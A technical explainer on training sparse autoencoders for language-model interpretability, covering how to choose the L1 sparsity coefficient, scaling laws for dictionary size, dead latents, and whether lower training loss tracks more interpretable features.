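The √n scaling makes λ comparable across model sizes only if the number of features active at once grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, because each feature then keeps the same typical strength as the vectors get longer. At λ = 5, an isolated latent fires only if its input is at least 2.5. That threshold is 11% of the average vector's length in 512 dimensions (22.6), but only 4% in 4,096 dimensions (64). If wider models have only slightly more features active at once, λ = 5 is a weaker penalty for them than for small ones.

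Templeton and colleagues scaled their activations slightly differently, so that the average squared length was n, and warned that their coefficient of 5 was meaningful only with this normalisation. The difference matters little unless vector lengths vary a lot. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their synthetic activations lengths with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 5, to match one layer of the language model Pythia-160m. For vectors like these, the two conventions differ by less than 2%.

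### Sweeping λ

Once the units are fixed, the next step is to train several SAEs that differ only in λ. Anthropic published the following results for small transformers with one and four layers. Every SAE had 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps with a batch size of 4,096. "MLP" is the layer of neurons inside a transformer block.

| Site | λ | L0 | L1 | Normalised MSE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
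| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 38.7 | 11.6 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 95.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 10 | 26.5 | 39.4 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
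| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

A larger λ always gives fewer active latents and worse reconstruction, but the size of the effect depends on the site. Doubling λ from 5 to 10 divides L0 by 1.9 in the one-layer model, by 2.6 in the four-layer model's MLP and by 3.8 in its residual stream. At λ = 2, L0 ranges from 82 to 264 across sites, even though the activations were already normalised. A coefficient copied from another model therefore gives only a rough idea of the L0 to expect, even in the right units.

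Each additional active latent also improves the loss recovered by less as λ falls. In the one-layer model, lowering λ from 10 to 5 adds about 19 active latents per token and 5 percentage points of loss recovered. Lowering it further to 2 adds another 61 latents but only 1.9 points. The curve flattens more gradually for the residual stream, where the second step adds 48 latents and still gains 5.3 points. A researcher looking for a bend in the curve would find one for the one-layer model but hardly one for the residual stream.

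A few runs are enough to estimate the λ for a desired L0 by drawing a straight line between neighbouring points on logarithmic axes. For an L0 of 50 in the four-layer MLP, this gives a λ of about 6.4, which is only a first guess because the slope changes along the curve.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wanted to compare SAE designs at the same L0, for values from 15 to 45, so they wrote a controller that adjusts the sparsity coefficient during training until L0 reaches its target. This avoids a sweep when the target L0 is already known. However, each run finishes with its own coefficient, so the losses of two runs are not comparable unless their coefficients happen to match.

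### Why the loss cannot choose

The one-layer rows of the table make it possible to score each SAE with coefficients other than its own. The calculation needs the squared error in the same units as the L1 penalty. Assume that the MLP has 512 neurons, like the one Bricken and colleagues studied, and that the squared error is about 512 times the normalised MSE. For the run trained at λ = 5, the error is then 33.8 and the L1 penalty is 11.6, so its loss with a coefficient of 5 is 33.8 + 5 × 11.6, or about 92. The same calculation for all three runs gives:

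| Coefficient used for scoring | Trained at λ = 2 | Trained at λ = 5 | Trained at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **50** | 57 | 81 |
| 5 | 102 | **92** | 103 |
| 10 | 188 | 150 | **138** |

Each run has the lowest loss under the coefficient it trained with. This result doesn't depend much on the assumed conversion factor, because it holds for any value between about 344 and 687. It is also expected, since training at λ = 5 searches for the SAE with the lowest loss at λ = 5. If the search succeeds, no SAE of the same size and design can have a lower loss at λ = 5, including one trained at λ = 2 or 10.

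Comparing each run's own training loss is no better, because a smaller coefficient always gives a lower minimum. The losses are 50, 92 and 138, with the lowest at λ = 2. Even the SAE that is best at λ = 10 would have a lower loss at λ = 2, because its L1 penalty would have a smaller weight, and training at λ = 2 could lower the loss further. Choosing the coefficient with the lowest training loss would therefore drive λ to zero, as with the adjustable prior in Olshausen's derivation.

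Scoring every run with the same coefficient also doesn't help, because choosing that coefficient is the same decision as choosing λ. Under the same assumptions, the run at λ = 2 has the lowest loss for any scoring coefficient below about 3.2, the run at λ = 5 has the lowest from there to about 7.5, and the run at λ = 10 has the lowest above that.

The table's one practical use is to catch failed training runs. If an SAE trained at λ = 5 has a higher loss than one trained at λ = 10 when both losses are computed at λ = 5, the first run has not come close to its minimum. It may have needed more steps or a different learning rate, and its L0 and loss recovered are weak evidence of what λ = 5 can achieve.

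### What to choose by

Anthropic's criterion was how useful the features were for later analysis. Applying it means reading latents from each run, ideally sampled at random and read without knowing which run they came from. This is slow, so researchers usually rule out some L1 coefficients with faster measures first.

Loss recovered can serve as a minimum standard. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* suggests aiming for more than 90%, because deleting the layer is such an easy baseline to beat, and expresses concern about interpreting an SAE that recovers only 79%. The same percentage is a lower standard at some sites than at others. Suppose a model has a next-token loss of 3 and deleting one MLP layer raises it to 4. Recovering 90% then leaves the loss at 3.1, an increase of 0.1. If deleting the residual stream raises the loss to 11, recovering 90% leaves it at 3.8,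 an increase of 0.8. It is safer to look at the increase in next-token loss as well as the percentage.

L0 limits how much a person has to read for each token, and researchers have mostly relied on rules of thumb for it. *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (Burget, 2024) mentions a rule of thumb of "20-100 for most models" and contrasts it with the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, for which Templeton and colleagues reported an average L0 of fewer than 300. The larger number might be reasonable for a larger model, but it also shows that the field followed the rule loosely.

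Joseph Bloom, who has trained SAEs for public use, replied to Burget that researchers should be careful "not to cargo-cult the stat". He thought the true number of active features might be very high, and that the right L0 could depend on model size or context length. He also suggested removing weak activations after training to check whether many of the extra latents hardly affect the reconstruction. A range such as 20–100 is therefore best treated as a convention about readability. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that there is a correct L0 and that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 below it.

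Anthropic's default of λ = 5 is the only coefficient in the sweep that meets both of these rough standards at all three sites. Six of the nine runs have an L0 between 20 and 100 and recover more than 90% of the loss. In the one-layer model, all three coefficients pass, though λ = 2 and λ = 10 are right at the edges of the L0 range. In the four-layer MLP, only λ = 5 passes. In the residual stream, λ = 2 and λ = 5 pass, but λ = 5 recovers just 90.4% of the loss, so a value between 2 and 5 might be better there. Choosing between values that pass still requires looking at the features.

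Feature density histograms can show problems that the average L0 does not. Bricken and colleagues grouped their histograms by L1 coefficient and checked how many latents were in the interpretable, higher-density hump and how rare the rarest of them were. They found this a decent guide to the quality they perceived, and quick enough to use while trying out changes. A good λ would put many latents in that hump and few in the ultralow-density one. When a large coefficient and a large dictionary made the humps overlap, they could still separate them by also plotting each latent's offset and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors.

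Neel Nanda's replication, which Bricken and colleagues published alongside their paper, had no dead latents, but more than half of its latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Such latents add little to the average L0 and don't count as dead, so neither measure would show that half the dictionary was nearly useless.

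### Choosing by a task score

A researcher with labelled data can choose λ by how well the latents match the labels. Simon and Zou (2024) did this in *InterPLM* with ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. Their labels came from Swiss-Prot, a database where biologists have marked features such as binding sites and structural motifs on many proteins.

Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs on each of the model's six layers, with L1 coefficients from 0.07 to 0.2 and learning rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. They had used L0 and loss recovered to narrow these ranges in early experiments. To make the final choice, they found the latent in each SAE with the highest F1 score for each of 135 Swiss-Prot labels. F1 combines precision (how much of a latent's activity falls on the label) with recall (how many of the labelled regions the latent finds). They picked the SAE whose best F1 scores had the highest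 average across the labels.

Simon and Zou had to adjust the measure because latents tended to be more specific than the labels. One latent fires on just two positions in a type of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never fires in the wrong place, but it covers only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids. They counted a region as found if the latent fired anywhere inside it, which raised this latent's recall to 100%. Without that change, the selection would have favoured broad latents over precise ones.

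The chosen SAEs had L1 coefficients between 0.08 and 0.1 and recovered 98.4% to 100% of the loss. These coefficients are hard to convert into other units because the printed formula may not match the code. The formula sums the squared error over the 320 entries of the activation vector but divides by the dictionary size, 10,240. Under this formula, a coefficient of 0.1 is equivalent to 1,024 with a summed error. It seems more likely that the code divides by 320, which would make the equivalent 32, before any correction for the length of the vectors.

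The score distinguishes a trained model from one with shuffled weights, which automated interpretability failed to do in Bricken and colleagues' experiments. When Simon and Zou shuffled the protein model's weights and repeated the whole procedure, none of the resulting SAEs' latents matched the biological concepts, whereas the real model's SAEs had up to 2,548 matching latents per layer. The shuffled model's latents did match individual amino acids, so a score based on such simple labels would have been much less informative.

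However, this method counts only the best latent for each label, so an SAE could score highest with 135 good latents and thousands of poor ones. The Swiss-Prot concepts account for fewer than 20% of the latents. The learning rate also varied between the runs, so the result does not isolate the effect of λ. No database as comprehensive as Swiss-Prot exists for ordinary language models, but a researcher who wants an SAE for a particular purpose can label examples of the relevant concepts and use them to choose λ. The chosen SAE may be poor for concepts outside the labelled set.

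### Signs that λ is too high or too low

The following signs are quick to check after a run. None is conclusive, because other settings can produce most of them.

| What to look at | λ may be too high | λ may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Only a handful of latents per token | Hundreds in a small model, or a large share of the dictionary |
| Loss recovered | Below about 90%, even with a wide dictionary | Close to 100%, and hardly lower at a larger λ |
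| Feature densities | Many dead latents, or humps that run together | Many latents that fire on a large share of tokens |
| Strength of activations | Much weaker than the strengths that reconstruct best | Many weak activations on unrelated text |
| Meaning of latents | Many narrow versions of one common token | Latents with several unrelated meanings |

Prasanth K aimed for an L0 of 20–50, but the tuning runs gave values from 7.5 (labelled "too sparse") to 7,941 ("too dense"). The larger figure is 48% of the SAE's 16,384 latents. An encoder with random weights and no offset would switch on about half of its latents for any input, so an L0 near half the dictionary suggests that the penalty is having almost no effect. In that case, the units are the first thing to check. Prasanth K also changed the normalisation and learning rate between some of the runs, so the runs do not show how L0 depends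 on λ alone.

Narrow latents are harder to judge. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. One latent for "the" in physics gives a sparser code than separate latents for "the" and physics, so they wondered whether the L1 penalty "may be pushing the model too far towards sparsity". They thought the transformer probably also uses such combinations to some extent, because these combinations allow sharper predictions of the next word. Retraining with a smaller λ is a partial test. If separate latents for "the" and physics replace the combined ones, the penalty was at least partly responsible.

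Weak activations on unrelated text do not prove that λ is low either. Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script is one of their clearest. Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens on which it fires strongly, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active. Burget noticed similar "leaky" behaviour in the Claude 3 Sonnet latents. A larger λ would remove some of these activations, but it would also weaken the strong ones and remove some correct weak activations.

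Dead latents and poor reconstruction often have causes other than λ. Bricken and colleagues also linked dead latents to a high learning rate, a small batch size, repeated data and too many training steps. A narrow dictionary reconstructs poorly at any reasonable L0, and *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* ranks width as the most important factor in the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered. Lowering λ for a narrow dictionary would raise the loss recovered, but only by making more latents active on each token. It is better to correct these settings first while holding λ fixed, because the loss can be compared fairly between runs that share a coefficient.

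## Using the loss at a fixed coefficient to tune everything else

Once λ is fixed, training a dictionary becomes an ordinary machine-learning problem with a single loss to minimise. A researcher can try different learning rates, initialisations or numbers of latents and keep whichever gives the lowest loss. In 2024, Anthropic used this approach to decide how to divide a compute budget between latents and training steps, and which changes to its training method to adopt.

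### Dividing a compute budget

Developers of language models use scaling laws to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. They train many small models, measure how the loss depends on model size and training time, and extrapolate. In April 2024, Anthropic applied the same method to SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of its four-layer transformer.

At each training step, the SAE multiplies a batch of vectors by its encoder and decoder matrices, whose sizes are proportional to the number of latents. If the batch size and the dimension of the vectors stay the same, compute is therefore proportional to latents times steps. Training 131,072 latents for 200,000 steps costs the same as training 65,536 for 400,000 steps or 262,144 for 100,000. The procedure has six steps:

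1. Fix λ, the learning rate, the batch size and everything else except the numbers of latents and steps.
2. Train SAEs with many combinations of latents and steps.
3. For each compute budget, find the combination with the lowest loss. With too few latents, the dictionary has no room for rarer features. With too many, there are too few steps to train them.
4. Plot the lowest loss, the best number of latents and the best number of steps against compute. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line.
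5. Extend the lines to choose the number of latents and steps for a larger budget.
6. Sweep the learning rate at several of the best combinations, fit a power law to the best rates, and extend that line too.

Anthropic expected the qualitative trends from the four-layer model to apply broadly, but the details to vary with the model, the layer and the training method. According to a companion note, the loss on a fixed dataset fell consistently as the number of latents grew into the millions. Large dictionaries trained with the 2023 method often had higher losses, many dead latents or many near-duplicates.

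Templeton and colleagues then followed the procedure on Claude 3 Sonnet. With the best choice of latents and steps, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best numbers of latents and steps also grew approximately as power laws, with latents growing somewhat faster. Their exponents must add up to one because compute is proportional to latents times steps. If the best number of latents grew as compute to the power 0.6, for example, the best use of ten times as much compute would be about 4 times as many latents and 2.5 times as many steps. The best learning rate fell as compute grew, and the team used that trend to narrow the range of rates they tried for the large runs.

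Tuning the learning rate last may bias the result. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao et al. (2024) found that, for TopK SAEs, the largest learning rate at which training converges is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents. If L1 SAEs behave similarly, a fixed rate that suits a small dictionary is too high for a large one, and the sweep will underestimate the value of extra latents. Anthropic acknowledged that tuning the learning rate jointly with the other two settings might change the trends.

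The straight line for the loss can't continue forever either. The L1 term is positive whenever any latent is active, so the loss must level off above zero. Gao and colleagues' SAEs have no L1 penalty, but their fits were still much better when they added a constant for error that no amount of compute removes. They suggested that some of the activations might be unstructured noise. You can check an extrapolation by fitting the line without the largest budget and seeing whether it predicts that budget's loss.

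### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Choosing the number of latents by loss means comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Gao and colleagues say that comparing their reconstruction error is "not a fair comparison" because a larger dictionary has a looser information bottleneck. Specifying which 100 latents are active takes about 1,475 bits if there are a million to choose from, but about 1,975 bits if there are 34 million. The larger dictionary can pass on a third more information at the same L0, so it should reconstruct better even if its latents are no easier to understand. The L1 penalty doesn't correct for this because it penalizes activation, not the number of latents available.

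They also question the aim of getting the lowest loss for a given budget. That aim makes sense for language models, which people use for their predictions, but people use SAEs for their latents. Their alternative is to train each dictionary until it stops improving, though they think the ideal is somewhere between the two. Templeton and colleagues' own reasoning also favors longer training. They note that the data required is proportional to the number of features if an SAE must see each feature a fixed number of times to learn it. In that case steps should grow as fast as latents, but the compute-optimal rule makes them grow more slowly. With the exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 used above, each tenfold increase in compute would leave 37% fewer training examples per latent.

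A larger dictionary can reach a lower loss without learning new features. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a blog post that compares SAEs trained on the same layer, finds that some of the larger SAE's new latents are finer, sparser versions of latents in the smaller one. These new latents carry similar information to the originals and mostly reduce the sparsity penalty.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how far this could go. They treat training as a problem of allocating N latents among features to minimise the average loss:

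$$\min_{n_1,n_2,\dots}\ \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i n_i=N$$

Here pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it has nᵢ latents. Suppose first that each feature is a single direction with a fixed strength. One latent is then enough for each feature, so the best SAE with N latents gives one to each of the N most common features. If frequencies fall off as i^−(1+α), the part of the loss that more latents can remove is proportional to N^−α. This power law is desirable because every reduction in loss comes from a new feature.

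The loss can follow the same kind of curve for a less useful reason. If a feature is a curve or surface, an SAE can keep lowering the loss by dividing that feature among more latents. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points around a circle, and the loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents. Suppose the loss on every feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents on that feature and β is smaller than α. The total loss then falls as N^−β, but the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many latents would find about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

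Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave like this, because α and β depend on features nobody can list. Michaud and colleagues also found a reason for optimism, because the loss stopped improving after a few latents when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction. A smooth power law is compatible with both cases, so it cannot show that a larger dictionary has found new features.

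### The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained their three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with λ = 5. Each explained at least 65% of the variance. The table shows how many latents were live, meaning they fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents | Live latents gained per 100 added |
|---|---|---|---|
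| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | – |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 54 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 31 |

The formula for the loss explains why the larger dictionaries had lower losses despite their higher dead shares. A dead latent has an activation of zero, so it adds nothing to the error or the penalty. Deleting all 22 million dead latents from the largest dictionary would not change its loss on those ten million tokens. The loss depends only on the live latents, and the largest dictionary had more than 11 times as many of those as the smallest.

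At a fixed size, dead latents raise the loss indirectly, because they leave fewer live ones to reconstruct the activations. Gao and colleagues report that dead latents made the reconstruction error substantially worse. Someone choosing between sizes, however, needs to count the live latents separately. Templeton and colleagues' survey of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods supports using that count. They found that how rare a concept could be and still have its own latent depended on the number of live latents, in much the same way for all three dictionaries.

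Because of the dead latents, the scaling law also reflects the training method as much as the activations. With the compute used for the 34-million-latent run, a dictionary of 11.7 million latents could have trained for almost three times as long. If a better method had kept all of those latents alive, the smaller dictionary might have matched the larger one's loss, but a sweep with the old method can't show whether it would. The waste was avoidable, since Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead latents in a dictionary of 16 million, compared with up to 90% without countermeasures. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, as Anthropic did, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

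Anthropic had suggested in its February 2024 notes that the cause was the L1 penalty "killing off features before they find a useful direction". A latent that points in a useless direction increases the loss whenever it fires, so training pushes it to stop firing. In January 2025, after replacing the L1 penalty, Anthropic described two remedies. It added a small penalty on latents that do not fire, and set the initial encoder offsets so that about 10,000 latents fire on each vector at the start. It still used scaling laws to choose the learning rate and number of steps.

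Other studies confirm that the share of dead latents often increases with dictionary size, but the activations being reconstructed matter at least as much. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) compares dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents at an L0 of 32. At layer 7, the dead share rose from 1.6% to 17.1% in the residual stream and from 84.8% to 94.0% in the attention outputs, where four times as many latents gave only 57% more live ones. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports an increase from 77.4% to 89.4% at one layer of Qwen3-8B when the dictionary size tripled. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the same SAE design and settings left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on the protein-structure model AlphaFold3. The paper attributes the difference to dimensions with extreme activations, whose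 effect is visible before training starts.

Part of the increase on Claude 3 Sonnet may also come from the definition of "dead". A latent that fires on average once in ten million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of that size. Larger dictionaries learn rarer features, so the test misclassifies more of their latents as dead. This probably doesn't account for most of the 65%. Templeton and colleagues expected improvements in training to reduce the number of dead latents.

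### The 1% rule

Anthropic tested each change to its training method by comparing the loss with and without it at several values of λ and several dictionary and transformer sizes, on both MLP and residual-stream activations. Its researchers were generally excited by changes that either consistently lowered the loss by at least 1% or left the loss about the same and made the method simpler.

A scaling law can be used to estimate how much extra compute would give the same 1% improvement in loss. For illustration, if the loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, lowering it by 1% through scale alone takes about 22% more compute. With an exponent of −0.1, it takes about 11% more. A small percentage improvement can therefore justify changing the method.

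Testing in many settings also protects against being misled by chance, since two runs that differ only in their random starting weights will not have exactly the same loss. A researcher with fewer settings can repeat each run instead. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, trains each model with three random seeds, which set both the starting weights and the data order.

The February notes describe a bug in Anthropic's implementation of "ghost grads", a method that gives dead latents a training signal. The bug treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and removing it made the loss worse. By March, after other changes had lowered its training losses, Anthropic no longer saw a meaningful benefit from several earlier improvements, including ghost grads. A 1% gain measured on one method therefore may not carry over to another, and gains from separate changes do not necessarily add up.

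The rule also doesn't distinguish between the two parts of the loss. In the one-layer run at λ = 5, whose loss was about 92 by the earlier estimate, the error contributed 34 and the penalty 58. A 1% reduction in the total could come from a 2.7% lower error with the same penalty, or from a 1.6% lower penalty with the same error. Reporting both terms beside the total shows which one changed, but not whether the features improved. In August 2024, Anthropic described its belief that a lower loss meant better features as a "strong prior" based on earlier experiments.

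### Why not compare L0 instead

An alternative is to plot reconstruction error or loss recovered against L0, both of which are easier to interpret than the combined loss. Anthropic warned that this requires care because L0 can be unstable. It cited the pair of runs mentioned earlier, in which training half as many latents for twice as long lowered L0 by 30% but changed MSE and L1 by less than 1%.

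This can happen when latents have inputs just above the λ/2 threshold. At λ = 5, an isolated latent with an input of 2.505 has an activation of 0.005. Turning it off raises the squared error by 0.025 and lowers the penalty by almost the same amount. In the one-layer run with an L0 of 38.7, turning off 12 such latents would lower L0 by about 30% and L1 by about 0.5%, raise the squared error by less than 1%, and leave the loss practically unchanged. Weak activations are common enough in that run to make this plausible, since the average activation (L1 divided by L0) is only 0.3.

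Anthropic's two runs also used the same compute, because one had half as many latents but trained for twice as many steps. The loss curve is flat near the best split of a compute budget between latents and steps, so quite different combinations should have almost equal losses. A researcher can then choose the combination with the lowest L0 or the fewest dead latents.

L0 is more stable after removing the weakest activations. Templeton and colleagues observed that rounding small activations to zero could make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. It is also hard to compare SAE designs with different penalties without matching their L0. *Beyond SAEs* accepts L1 runs within 15% of its target L0, but a run at the bottom of that range has an L0 26% lower than one at the top, which is almost as large a gap as in Anthropic's example.

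### When two losses are comparable

Two losses are comparable only if the runs share the same activations, scaling, λ, penalty and evaluation data.

Losses are comparable only when the SAEs are trained on activations from the same model, layer and site. At λ = 5, Anthropic's normalised error was 0.066 for the one-layer MLP and 0.163 for the four-layer model's residual stream, which doesn't mean that the first dictionary was better. Scaling trends also differ between layers. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted reconstruction error separately at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 published JumpReLU SAEs, and found that the benefit of a wider dictionary varied with the geometry of each layer's activations. Only two dictionary widths were available at every layer, so most of the individual slopes are rough, but the variation is a good reason not to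 reuse a scaling law from another layer.

**Scaling.** Everyone should calculate the normalising constant once and reuse it. Multiplying the activations by 1.01 raises the squared error by about 2% and the L1 penalty by about 1%. For the one-layer run, this change would raise the loss by about 1.4%, which is more than the improvement Anthropic looks for.

The coefficient λ has to be the same when the penalty is written as a sum over latents, whatever number appears in the code. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) trains dictionaries of 4,096 to 65,536 latents with a penalty on the mean activation. If that mean includes all latents, the same coefficient penalizes each activation 16 times less in the largest dictionary than in the smallest. For its GPT-2 models, the study also divides the coefficient by the dictionary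 size, which makes the difference 256 times. A lower loss in the largest dictionary would then partly reflect the weaker penalty.

A change that reduces shrinkage can improve reconstruction without changing the dictionary, as Anthropic pointed out in June 2024. It can also raise the L1 loss. In the earlier example with an input of 10, restoring the activation from 7.5 to 10 removes the error but raises the loss from 43.75 to 50. The loss used to compare runs should also exclude terms that temporarily aid training. Anthropic left out the ghost-grads term when it compared runs with ghost grads.

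**Evaluation data.** It is best to calculate both losses on the same tokens, which neither SAE saw in training. Using unseen tokens matters less if each activation vector is used only once in training, as in Templeton and colleagues' work, because the training loss already comes from vectors new to the SAE. It matters more when a run repeats its data, as in the GPT-2 study above, which used eight passes. The runs should also have finished their schedules. In its August 2024 tests, Anthropic varied training time by taking checkpoints from full-length runs before the final reduction in learning rate. Those checkpoints probably have higher losses than complete runs of the same length, so a sweep over training steps should use a separate run for each length.

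## Testing whether lower loss goes with better features

Testing whether a lower loss goes with better features requires several dictionaries with different losses and a measure of quality that does not depend on the loss. In Bricken and colleagues' blind scoring, latents beat neurons by a wide margin, but the scoring did not compare dictionaries with each other. A dictionary with a higher loss might have beaten the neurons by just as much.

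It also matters why the losses differ. An SAE that has barely trained has a high loss and poor latents, so loss and quality will usually improve together over a training run. We can infer little from this about two finished SAEs whose losses differ by 1%. Comparisons between dictionary sizes or SAE designs are harder tests, and closer to the choices researchers face.

Anthropic's claim is about the full training loss, which is the squared error plus the L1 penalty at a fixed λ. Among the studies discussed here, only Anthropic's compares this loss with measures of quality. The others use MSE or another measure of reconstruction alone, and mostly compare SAEs with similar L0. A TopK SAE's training loss is just MSE, apart from any term for reviving dead latents, so results about MSE test its training loss. Those results are weaker evidence about L1 SAEs, because an L1 SAE can lower its loss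 by reducing the penalty while its MSE stays the same.

### Anthropic's test of the full loss

In August 2024, Anthropic described two automated evaluations of how interpretable an SAE's latents are. In both, a language model is given examples of text that activate a latent and predicts how the latent behaves on other text. Neither evaluation uses the SAE's reconstructions.

The contrastive evaluation starts from about 100 concepts, such as photosynthesis, sarcasm and pretending to like food. For each concept, a language model writes one sentence that involves it and another that does not but is otherwise as similar as possible. The judge then sees examples for a latent that fires on only one of the two sentences and has to pick that sentence, so guessing would be right half the time. The team designed this evaluation in response to a failure it often saw, in which a latent that seemed to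 represent flowers would fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another. The team scored the answers both with equal weights and with more weight on strong activations.

In the sort evaluation, the judge sees the strongest examples for each of two latents, plus one further passage, and decides which latent is more likely to fire on it. Anthropic used it to test whether a latent's strongest examples predict its other activations, and whether the judge could distinguish the closely related latents that SAEs often contain.

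The team trained L1 SAEs on a medium-sized language model and used Claude 3 Haiku as the judge. The standard SAE had about 260,000 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. The team varied the number of latents or training tokens and plotted the scores against the loss. Scores on the sort evaluation with randomly chosen pairs of latents, and on the contrastive evaluation under each of its two weightings, improved fairly consistently as the loss fell. One run often fell outside this pattern, but it was trained on only 32 million tokens.

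Anthropic was using the loss to test the measures, so their agreement with it does not confirm the proxy. It had many candidate measures and wanted to know which to trust. Because of its "strong prior" in favour of the loss, it kept the measures that tracked the loss and took a failure to track it as a sign that a measure was unreliable, so no result could have counted against the loss.

When a team chooses among many measures, at least one is likely to agree with the loss by chance. Suppose a team trains four SAEs and computes 20 measures that are unrelated to the loss and to each other. Each measure has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking the SAEs in exactly the order of their losses, so there is a 57% chance that at least one does. Anthropic's measures had a better rationale than random ones, and three of them agreed, but the plots are still weak evidence for the proxy. Judging how weak would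 require the results for the rejected measures.

The choice of measures also matters when comparing dictionary sizes. Larger dictionaries often contain several narrow versions of one latent, which a judge may struggle to tell apart. The version of the sort evaluation that Anthropic kept uses randomly chosen pairs, which will rarely include two such latents, so it mostly misses this problem.

Anthropic then used its three measures to compare six SAE variants. Outside researchers had proposed several designs that reduce shrinkage and reach a lower L0 at the same MSE. The team suspected that these designs might lower L0 without making the latents more interpretable. It applied the main change from each design to its own training settings, kept the number of latents and training tokens fixed, and varied the sparsity coefficient. It plotted L0 and the three measures against MSE.

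The new variants all beat the standard L1 SAE but scored about the same as one another. The team thought its evaluations were too coarse to rank them and suggested choosing by other properties, such as ease of use. It also took the variants' better scores as validating its method of analysis, which again assumes part of what is being tested.

This comparison uses MSE rather than the full training loss. At the same MSE, the standard SAE's latents were less interpretable, so MSE alone is a poor guide to interpretability when designs differ. The sparsity-reconstruction curve was a better guide, because the variants with a better curve also scored higher for interpretability.

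The study also weakened an earlier counterexample. Templeton and colleagues had found that a tanh penalty improved their proxy metrics but made features less interpretable. By August, Anthropic no longer saw this problem. Its best guess was that its newer training method had fixed the problem, but Anthropic had not tested which change was responsible.

### MSE and quality in TopK SAEs

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, at several values of L0, and measured their quality in four ways. They did not choose these measures for their agreement with the loss.

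**Downstream loss.** At a fixed L0, MSE and the increase in next-token loss from using the reconstruction followed a clean power law as the dictionary grew. Low MSE is therefore a good sign, at least within one SAE design, that the reconstruction preserves the information the model uses to predict the next token. At the same MSE, TopK SAEs increased next-token loss less than SAEs with other activation functions did.

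Even a small disturbance can make a model's predictions considerably worse. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

**Probe loss.** The team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, covering properties such as sentiment and language. For each task, they fitted a logistic classifier to each latent separately and kept the lowest classification loss:

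$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\big]$$

Here y is the correct label (0 or 1), σ is the logistic function, and zᵢ is the value of latent i before the activation function. A latent can therefore score well on text where TopK would set it to zero. A larger dictionary also has more latents to choose from, which gives it an advantage even if its typical latent is no better.

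**Explainability.** Gao and colleagues used Neuron to Graph (N2G), which describes a latent as a set of short token patterns. N2G takes passages that activate the latent, finds the shortest ending of each that still activates it, and replaces tokens that make no difference with wildcards. The patterns can then predict where else the latent fires. They measured both recall and precision, because some interpretability scores depend mainly on recall. In their example, a latent fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" would have high recall but would often be wrong.

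**Sparsity of effects.** The team deleted one latent at a time and estimated how many of the model's next-token scores changed, at the current token and those that followed. The estimate was the squared ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm of the changes. It came to 10–14% of all scores for latents and 60% for single entries of the residual stream.

The table shows the main trends.

| Measure | More latents, same L0 | Higher L0, same number of latents |
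|---|---|---|
| MSE | Lower | Lower |
| Probe loss | Generally better | Better at first, then worse |
| N2G explainability | Better | Worse |
| Sparsity of effects | Generally better | Better at first, then worse |

At an L0 of 512, the trends no longer held. The activation vectors have only 768 entries, so reconstruction becomes easy, and many latents fire so often that N2G explains them trivially.

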